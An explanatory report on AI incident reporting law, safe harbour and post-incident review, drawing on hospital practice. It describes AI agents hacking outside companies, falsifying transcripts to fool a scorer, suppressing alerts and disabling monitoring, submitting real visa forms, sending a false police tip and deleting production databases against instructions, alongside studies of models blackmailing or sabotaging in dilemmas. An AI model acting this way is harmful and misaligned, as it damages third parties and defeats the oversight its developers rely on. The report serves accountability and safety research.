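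Critics say that this hides harm. It took five specialists to establish that the order of two numbers on a label mattered, and a family could have every document and still not realise it. Hospitals also influence what becomes secret, because they decide what to prepare for the outside body. In 2004 Florida's voters amended the state constitution to give patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the federal act did not let a hospital withhold incident reports that Florida law required it to keep, though the ruling still allows hospitals a private channel for learning.

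There is little evidence that the secrecy makes patients safer. Susan Scheutzow, a lawyer who compared US states in 1999, found no sign that stronger legal privilege led hospitals to act against more doctors who gave poor care. Twenty years later, the federal inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those found it valuable. But this is the hospitals' own opinion, and they might value the legal protection as much as the advice.

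Telling victims more may also cost hospitals less than they fear. From 2001 the University of Michigan's health system told patients about its errors and offered compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. Still, the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers had long warned about did not happen.

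### What AI companies have to report

As of December 2026, the binding duties come from the European Union and a few US states.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
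| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which usually means that someone has been hurt | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents and sets deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the European Commission's guidance also counts these breaches but isn't binding.

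California's law contains a second duty that matters for agents. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office their assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts these assessments and the incident reports from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents.

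No federal law clearly requires developers to report AI incidents, but the White House called for disclosure in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on real government and police websites. Within days it had put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July introduction of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would establish federal oversight and reporting in law.

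NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) the day after Michael's appointment. NIST sets technical standards, NSA protects national security systems and CISA defends civilian infrastructure. Their ten practices are voluntary, and the last three concern reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The definitions are the most useful part. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The agencies call such agents "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The definition of a control incident covers much of what hospitals would want to review, but it excludes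 events in which an attacker planted the instruction the agent obeyed.

### A hack below the threshold

At a California Assembly hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from the governor's emergency office said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

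Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had gone through the definition in July. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attack hurt nobody and cost far less than that. The fourth category requires no harm, but it has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
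- This did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
- The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not whether agents would attack a real company. They were unsure about deception, since nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents had hidden what they did. The falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reported sixteen days after the hearing strengthen the case for deception, although the agents' stated aim was to fool a scorer. The third condition remains the hardest to meet.

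So the law would have required a report only if certain facts were already known, and those facts came out only after an investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead ask for a short notice of anything unexpected that reveals dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, with details to follow. The federal definition of a control incident is much closer to their proposal. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and probably also what OpenAI's staff saw in late May, when agents were reaching the internet without permission.

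OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law. Its proposed test, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because the test includes conduct that "could" do this, it would cover some near misses. But developers would still not have to report an agent that stayed inside their own network, so the state might not have heard about the message board until the agents had acted against a third party.

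### Learning or accountability

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identified seven choices that any reporting system involves. The last column of the table shows how they apply to California's law.

| Choice | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies to account | Some of each |
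| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others, to a company, a government or another body | Developers and the public, to the emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mostly safety |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Harm, apart from the deception category |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
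| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | The public can't see the reports |
| What happens next | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A yearly summary, and penalties for breaking the law |

Anthropic's hacking exercises illustrate the fourth choice. The misconfigured internet connection was a hazard, and it became a situation once a model started work with the connection open. If the model had tried to enter a real company's system and failed, that would have been a near miss. It succeeded, which made it a harm event. If a law requires reports only at this last stage, three earlier chances to learn about the connection are lost.

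The first choice constrains most of the others. A regulator that fines people for what they report will soon receive fewer reports, so systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare. Wei and Heim suggest running a separate system for each, as US aviation does by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect confidential reports.

Copying the aviation system isn't enough, however. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme for railways, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely, and few of their employees belong to unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Wei and Heim therefore doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. The railway programme's low participation also weakens any claim that confidentiality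 and an independent recipient are sufficient.

Mandatory reporting has better evidence behind it for data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state breach-reporting laws. Where companies had to tell the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report them even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13% fall in complaints. A duty to report may thus reduce harm as well as reveal it, perhaps because companies take more care when they know they will have to disclose a breach. Definitions like California's may create similar loopholes, because a company's lawyers can interpret each condition separately.

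Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. GovAI's September brief focuses on extending mandatory reporting. It recommends covering near misses and internal use, which would directly address the California problem. It also identifies a gap in Europe, where OpenAI notified the authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but the rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

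GovAI's demand that developers preserve specified data may matter as much as the reporting itself. Wei and Heim cite cybersecurity research which found that firms expecting a lawsuit may deliberately write less down. Offering a safe harbour after an incident can't recover records that were never kept. For AI agents, the preservation requirement would have to cover models as well as logs, because outsiders could not test the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI had deactivated it.

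### Does safe harbour work?

A safe harbour might keep a report out of court, as the 2005 act does for hospitals' analyses, or reduce the penalty for the conduct itself, as aviation does for some honest mistakes. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which is sensible because the idea depends on many assumptions.

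It assumes, first, that liability discourages people from reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected their reports from discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior, and companies may not respond as physicians do. Still, an AI company's lawyers have good reason to worry. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is much of what a plaintiff has to prove.

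Companies may, however, face less liability than they fear. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no legal responsibility when their agents hack someone, because the main US computer-crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access. If so, a safe harbour from that law would give companies very little protection. The pressure on them would come from consumer-protection suits, damages claims and bad publicity, and no statute can protect them from bad publicity.

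The next assumption is that lower penalties would change a company's decision. Suppose an incident would cost a company *L* in penalties and damages if it became known, that it has a probability *p* of becoming known if the company says nothing, and that the law adds a penalty *C* for concealment. Looking only at money, the company does better to report when:

L < p × (L + C)

Let *L* be $100 million, *p* be 20% and *C* be $1 million, California's maximum for a single violation. Staying silent would then cost the company an expected $20 million or so, so it stays silent. To change that, a safe harbour would have to cut the cost of reporting by about 80%, or the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $400 million. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, so in this example the European penalty would be enough without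 a safe harbour. But *C* is zero whenever the law doesn't clearly require a report, as with Hugging Face in California.

The same arithmetic helps with the most serious objection, that safe harbour rewards negligence. A company could save money on containment, let its agents attack somebody's servers and then report promptly to get the discount. The objection is fairly weak for incidents that the company would otherwise have hidden. It expected to pay only about $20 million anyway, so the discount hardly changes its incentive to be careful, and the public gains a report. But if the victim has already noticed the attack, *p* is close to 100%, and the discount cuts the company's bill from $100 million to about $20 million in return for a report it had little choice but to make.

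This supports a narrow safe harbour. It should cover the company's candid analysis of causes, as well as near misses and failures inside the company, which nobody else is likely to discover. It should not cover harm to outsiders or reduce what they can claim. Aviation similarly excludes accidents and deliberate violations. On those terms, OpenAI could have been protected for reporting the failed May 8 attempt to get onto the internet, but not for the attack on Hugging Face two months later.

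Recklessness is harder to exclude because someone has to decide what counts as reckless. If executives did dismiss employees' warnings about monitoring, as the New York Times reported, a reviewer might well decide that OpenAI had forfeited protection. The evidence would be in the internal messages that the company would most like the safe harbour to cover. Medicine's rule would help, because records kept for ordinary business would stay available however the company labelled its later analysis.

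Finally, reports have to reach someone who can use them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that stop agencies from passing on what they learn about companies' internal use of models. If a state emergency office has nobody who can judge whether a training method is dangerous, and it can't share the report with federal experts who could, the company still gets its protection even though nobody learns from the report.

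Protection probably also needs to come with a duty to report, as the comparison of surgeons' and physicians' conferences suggested. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also describes an incentive that doesn't change liability. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. But a developer that didn't want to report could choose not to join, which is the problem the railway programme had.

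### California's suit and the European inquiries

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, without needing a report under SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a violation, which could make the total far larger.

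The complaint also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited the company's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report from the following month, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Prosecutors had similarly used RaDonda Vaught's disclosures against her. Other developers' lawyers have probably noticed that disclosures can be used this way.

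But the suit also gives developers a reason to disclose. The gap between 80 and 27 is part of the state's case that OpenAI misled the public, and a company that had disclosed all 80 would be harder to accuse of that. The suit's effect on developers probably depends on what a court finds. A loss based mainly on what OpenAI published would discourage publishing, while a loss based on what it left out would encourage fuller disclosure.

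Three weeks is too short to see the suit's effect, but the investigation before it offers a hint. Bonta announced the investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. After that date, OpenAI published both of the reports he later cited. So an active investigation did not stop the company from revealing embarrassing facts about its monitoring, though nobody outside the company knows what it decided not to publish.

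European authorities have sent a more discouraging signal. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, although it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. That investigation may have been informal, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, OpenAI prompted an investigation by filing a report it did not have to make. The Commission could reduce the discouraging effect by making clear that it objects to how little the notice contained.

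### What companies disclosed unprompted

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had been told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

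Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, although it had no safe harbour and probably no duty to report them under California's law. OpenAI's proposed amendment would not have changed that, since neither episode involved breaking into anyone's system. Its disclosure is evidence against the view that companies will stay silent unless the law protects them. However, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it other legal reasons to disclose bad news before investors bought.

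Other disclosures were slower or less willing. Fischer and Presta report that when an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its inquiry. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

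These delays followed discovery, so a legal deadline could have shortened them. In the Philadelphia case, however, the model sent its tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew. A 15-day limit that runs from discovery, as California's does, would have made almost no difference. The police would have heard sooner only if Anthropic had been monitoring more closely in July.

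## Turning findings into changes

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans to prevent a repeat of their 2026 incidents. OpenAI included its plan in its August technical report, and Anthropic published most of its plan on August 31.

### The companies' remedies, ranked

The table below ranks the companies' remedies by the corrective-action hierarchy. A strong remedy for agents has to work even if staff forget something or the model behaves badly. Some of the rankings are debatable.

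| Remedy | Level | Progress by September 2026 | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environments | Stronger | Anthropic had moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation. OpenAI was closing off its research systems in several layers. | No test of the new arrangements |
| Automatic blocking and shutdown | Stronger, if it recognises the attempt | Anthropic's was running. OpenAI was still building parts of its own. | Anthropic's check against its past incidents |
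| Monitoring that alerts staff | Intermediate | Both had expanded it. | Checks against past incidents, with mixed results |
| Retraining | Weaker to intermediate | Both were adding alignment training. | Experiments |
| Requirements for outside testers | Weaker | Anthropic had asked testers to commit to them. | None |
| Escalation rules | Weaker | OpenAI had time limits for alerts but was still drafting the triggers. | None |
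| New evaluations | Unranked, because they find faults without correcting them | Anthropic had added three scenarios to its tests before release. | They separate some models from others |

Isolation ranks highest because it works regardless of how the model tends to behave. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It searched recent tests run in its own sandboxes and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in to outside systems. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control.

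OpenAI's plan also lists unfinished work under the heading "Changes made". The company was still developing a tool to halt evaluations across all its systems and a way to end a run automatically when nobody answers an alert. Unlike the Alberta investigators' recommendations, the published plan doesn't set deadlines or assign responsibility, although an internal version may.

One of OpenAI's rules is precise enough to check. OpenAI expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this new rule, staff need a reason to let an activity continue, whereas in June on-call staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

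No study has yet shown that any of these remedies prevents a second incident. The closest evidence comes from running safeguards on the old transcripts, as Anthropic did with auto mode, a feature of its coding product that checks each action before the agent takes it. Auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying something similar.

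The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three incidents. But they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped a legitimate test too. For that reason, Anthropic leaves both safeguards off in hacking tests. It built its new blocking monitor for such tests and says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents. It gives no figures, and its engineers already knew what those incidents looked like.

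An easier remedy worked surprisingly well in OpenAI's preliminary experiments. When OpenAI gave models the standard instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, their tendency to compromise infrastructure in hacking tests fell more than a hundredfold. A hospital would rank written instructions near the bottom of the hierarchy. Models may follow them more consistently than tired staff do, but the software changed at the same time and may explain some of the drop. Some copies of Mythos 5 also attacked even after being explicitly told not to, so instructions are useful alongside a sealed network but are a poor substitute for one.

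OpenAI's own findings suggest another strong remedy, which is to remove broken tasks from its tests. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task has a solution before they run it, but no item in OpenAI's plan deals with this. OpenAI needs hard tasks to find the limits of a model's ability, so it can't drop every unsolved one, but it could remove those it knows to be broken. Agents will meet impossible tasks in ordinary work too, so they also need to learn when to stop.

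### Retraining on the failed case

Retraining a model on the case it got wrong resembles sending a nurse on a course after an error. Hospitals rank courses low among ways to prevent repeat errors, partly because people forget and staff leave. A correction to a model doesn't fade in that way, but the model may learn how to behave in that one case and little else.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older Claude models. They started with fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%.

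The researchers then changed the training examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons for resisting. That reduced the rate to about 3%, and a training set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%. But training on examples so similar to the test did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which looked for misbehaviour in other situations.

Training on a different kind of example carried over better. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI had no tools to misuse and no goal of its own to protect. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of dilemmas, but it produced the same improvement on the original test, and the model trained on it did best on the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer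 to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations without tools. Adding tool descriptions to those conversations reduced misbehaviour, even though the model did not need the tools. In the better hospital investigations, reviewers similarly looked beyond the nurse's mistake to gaps in her training.

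The experiments are limited because they used fictional dilemmas and models from one company, and blackmail in a short scenario is very different from a day-long hacking exercise. But Anthropic saw something similar in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in models from 2026, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

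Narrow retraining can therefore leave a company worse informed than before, because the model still has the fault but now passes the test that used to reveal it. Hospitals don't usually have this problem, because any errors a nurse makes after taking a course still show up in patients' records.

Results from Anthropic's newer models are more encouraging. On its test of biased reasoning, where lower scores are better, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5. Anthropic wasn't tracking this behaviour closely when it trained the newer models, so it can't have trained them to pass the test. It thinks better training tasks and more alignment exercises explain the improvement, but so much changed between models that other causes are possible.

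### What a recreated incident can prove

A company can check a remedy by recreating the incident and seeing whether the model fails again. Passing such a test means little unless some model can fail it, as one did in Anthropic's simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The researchers deliberately made the break-in easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill.

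The result provides little evidence about OpenAI's remedies. The test used only Claude models, and OpenAI has deactivated the research model that did most of the damage. A recreation directly tests retraining only if it uses the retrained model.

Passing also proves less than failing. If a model has a probability *p* of failing on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent fails in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So 150 clean runs are good evidence against a failure rate above 2%, but not against a lower one. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Showing that a remedy had brought the rate below that would take around 70,000 clean runs. Recreating the incident takes far fewer runs because each starts with the dangerous conditions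 in place, but for the same reason it can't show how often those conditions arise.

Models also often detect that these tests are simulations, which makes the results harder to interpret. A recreation may become less useful over time. Once it is part of the standard tests, a company that always releases the best-scoring version of a model is selecting for good results on it, even if nobody trains on it.

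A recreation is better at checking isolation, because the model's sincerity doesn't matter. Testers can tell a model to break out of the sandbox and see whether it succeeds. Anthropic asks its outside testers to do this under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Any escape reveals a hole to close. Even if the model fails to get out, a more capable one may find a hole, as OpenAI's agents did when they used previously unknown flaws, so the check needs repeating with each new model.

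### A proposed case conference

The following procedure for reviewing agent failures is a proposal. It combines practices from hospitals and AI companies, and nobody has tested the combination.

1. Choose cases by rule. Harm to an outsider or a breach of a test's boundaries puts a case on the agenda automatically, as a death does in surgery. Near misses also qualify, because one like the failed attempt at OpenAI on May 8 can give early warning of a later attack. The conference also reviews a few randomly chosen runs that nobody flagged, because hospitals that searched patients' records found far more harm than staff had reported.

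2. Freeze the evidence the same day. Staff copy the transcripts, the exact version of the model, its instructions and the surrounding software to a place where no agent can change them. They also copy any shared system the agents used. The message board at OpenAI held more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and a single transcript would have shown only a fraction of them.

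3. Ask someone who did not run the system to present the case. Those who did run it help to prepare and answer questions. Someone who was involved may leave things out, as Pauline Chen did. If an AI model reads the transcripts, it should not be one that took part. This step rests on a few cases, since nobody has measured whether the choice of presenter matters.

4. List rival causes and give each a test. The team writes down in advance which result would count against each cause. Anthropic's July diagnosis might not have survived this step, because Mythos 5 went on attacking when researchers made the real network more obvious. At least one cause on the list should be inconvenient for the company, since hospital teams tend to stop at causes that suit everyone.

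5. Protect the staff who report. The company promises in writing not to punish anyone for an honest mistake, or for halting a run that turns out to be harmless. Recklessness and concealment go to a separate process. Evidence that protection increases reporting by itself is thin, so the company also makes reporting a duty and tells each person what came of their report. It keeps the model's own admissions out of the rewards for its work.

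6. Agree on one strong action with a named owner. It has to remove the hazard or make it harmless. Weaker measures can accompany it but can't replace it. If a senior manager rejects the action, the record states who did so and why, as the RCA2 guidance requires.

7. Fix a date to check the result. The French hospitals that François and colleagues studied seldom did this formally. The checker repeats the original case, then tries one that looks different but has the same cause, because the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show that a model can improve on the first without improving on the second. The next conference opens with the results.

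8. Publish the case. Reports of seven earlier overdoses existed before the death in Alberta but were too hard to find. The company can leave out names and security flaws that nobody has fixed yet, as long as it says that it has left something out. It also keeps these accounts away from working agents, which in Vaid's experiments copied even cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

The main objection is that a thorough review takes days of staff time, and agents misbehave far too often for every case to get one. A company could hold full conferences on a handful of cases a month and just count the rest, much as Macrae proposes that hospitals count ordinary falls.

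### The PocketOS deletion as a case

Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports a well-known failure in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is a better example because the customer and the cloud provider, Railway, published conflicting accounts. Jer Crane wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours after the deletion, when his newest usable backup was three months old. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

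The case would qualify for review because it harmed PocketOS's customers. An earlier case involving the same coding agent, Cursor, might have qualified too. Crane writes that in December 2025 a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug.

The public evidence is mostly the deletion command and the agent's apology. A conference would need a neutral presenter and the transcript from before the deletion, which neither Crane nor Cursor has published. PocketOS, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic each know part of what happened, but nobody has the authority to bring all four together, so a case like this needs an outside host. Even with one, Crane's lawyers might object.

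The conference could then test the rival causes, using dummy storage and a dummy token:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The access token was too broad | Repeat the deletion with Railway's narrowest suitable token | The deletion still works |
| The agent confused live data with test data | Restart it at the credential problem, with the storage labelled as live | It deletes the storage as often as before |
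| The agent's rules did not cover this deletion | Restart it with a rule against deleting anything without permission | It deletes the storage as often as before |
| This model is unusually willing to act without asking | Restart other models at the same point | They delete the storage about as often |

The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, has partly answered the first question. Railway's narrowest token covers a single environment but allows any action within it. PocketOS had created its token to manage web addresses. If it needed to manage them for the live service, even the narrowest token could have deleted live data. Abdelwahab promised only to make the existing choices clearer. Limiting tokens to particular operations, as Crane demanded, would do more.

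The third cause may involve a gap in the wording of a rule. In its apology, the agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", which are commands for the software that tracks versions of code. Crane treats the deletion as a breach of that rule, but deleting storage at a cloud provider is not a git command.

Protection would matter most for the engineers. Someone at PocketOS left the token in a file, and someone at Railway built a route that deleted data immediately. Railway's chief executive told Crane that the deletion should have been impossible and that the company had tests for it. The people who wrote those tests could probably explain what they missed, if they weren't afraid of losing their jobs.

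Railway has already taken the strong action by extending its 48-hour delay to commands like the agent's, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on May 1. It also delayed the deletion of backups. The delay works whoever makes the mistake and doesn't depend on anyone remembering anything. But Abdelwahab's statement that the problem can't happen again goes too far, because an agent could still erase the records inside a database without deleting the storage that holds it.

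For the recheck, Railway could copy an engineer who had a similar accident two months earlier. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code destroyed the systems behind his online course platform, DataTalks.Club. He had left the file that listed his existing cloud systems on an old computer. When he copied it over, the agent loaded it during a clean-up and deleted everything on the list. The automatic backups disappeared too, and Amazon needed 24 hours to restore the database. Fortune (2026) gives a setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. Grigorev's account includes several other causes, including his decision to ignore the agent's advice to keep two projects separate. Combining them saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

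Every night, his system now builds a working database from the latest backup and runs a query on it. That checks whether he can recover his data, which is better than checking whether a backup exists. Every few months, Railway could similarly delete dummy storage by every available route, then try to restore it.

Grigorev published his account in early March, about seven weeks before PocketOS lost its data. He warned that backups can vanish with the database they are meant to protect, yet PocketOS relied on backups kept in the same storage as its data. Agents have continued to delete files elsewhere, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. A published case helps only those who read it and act on it, whereas Railway's delay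 also protects customers who have never heard of PocketOS.
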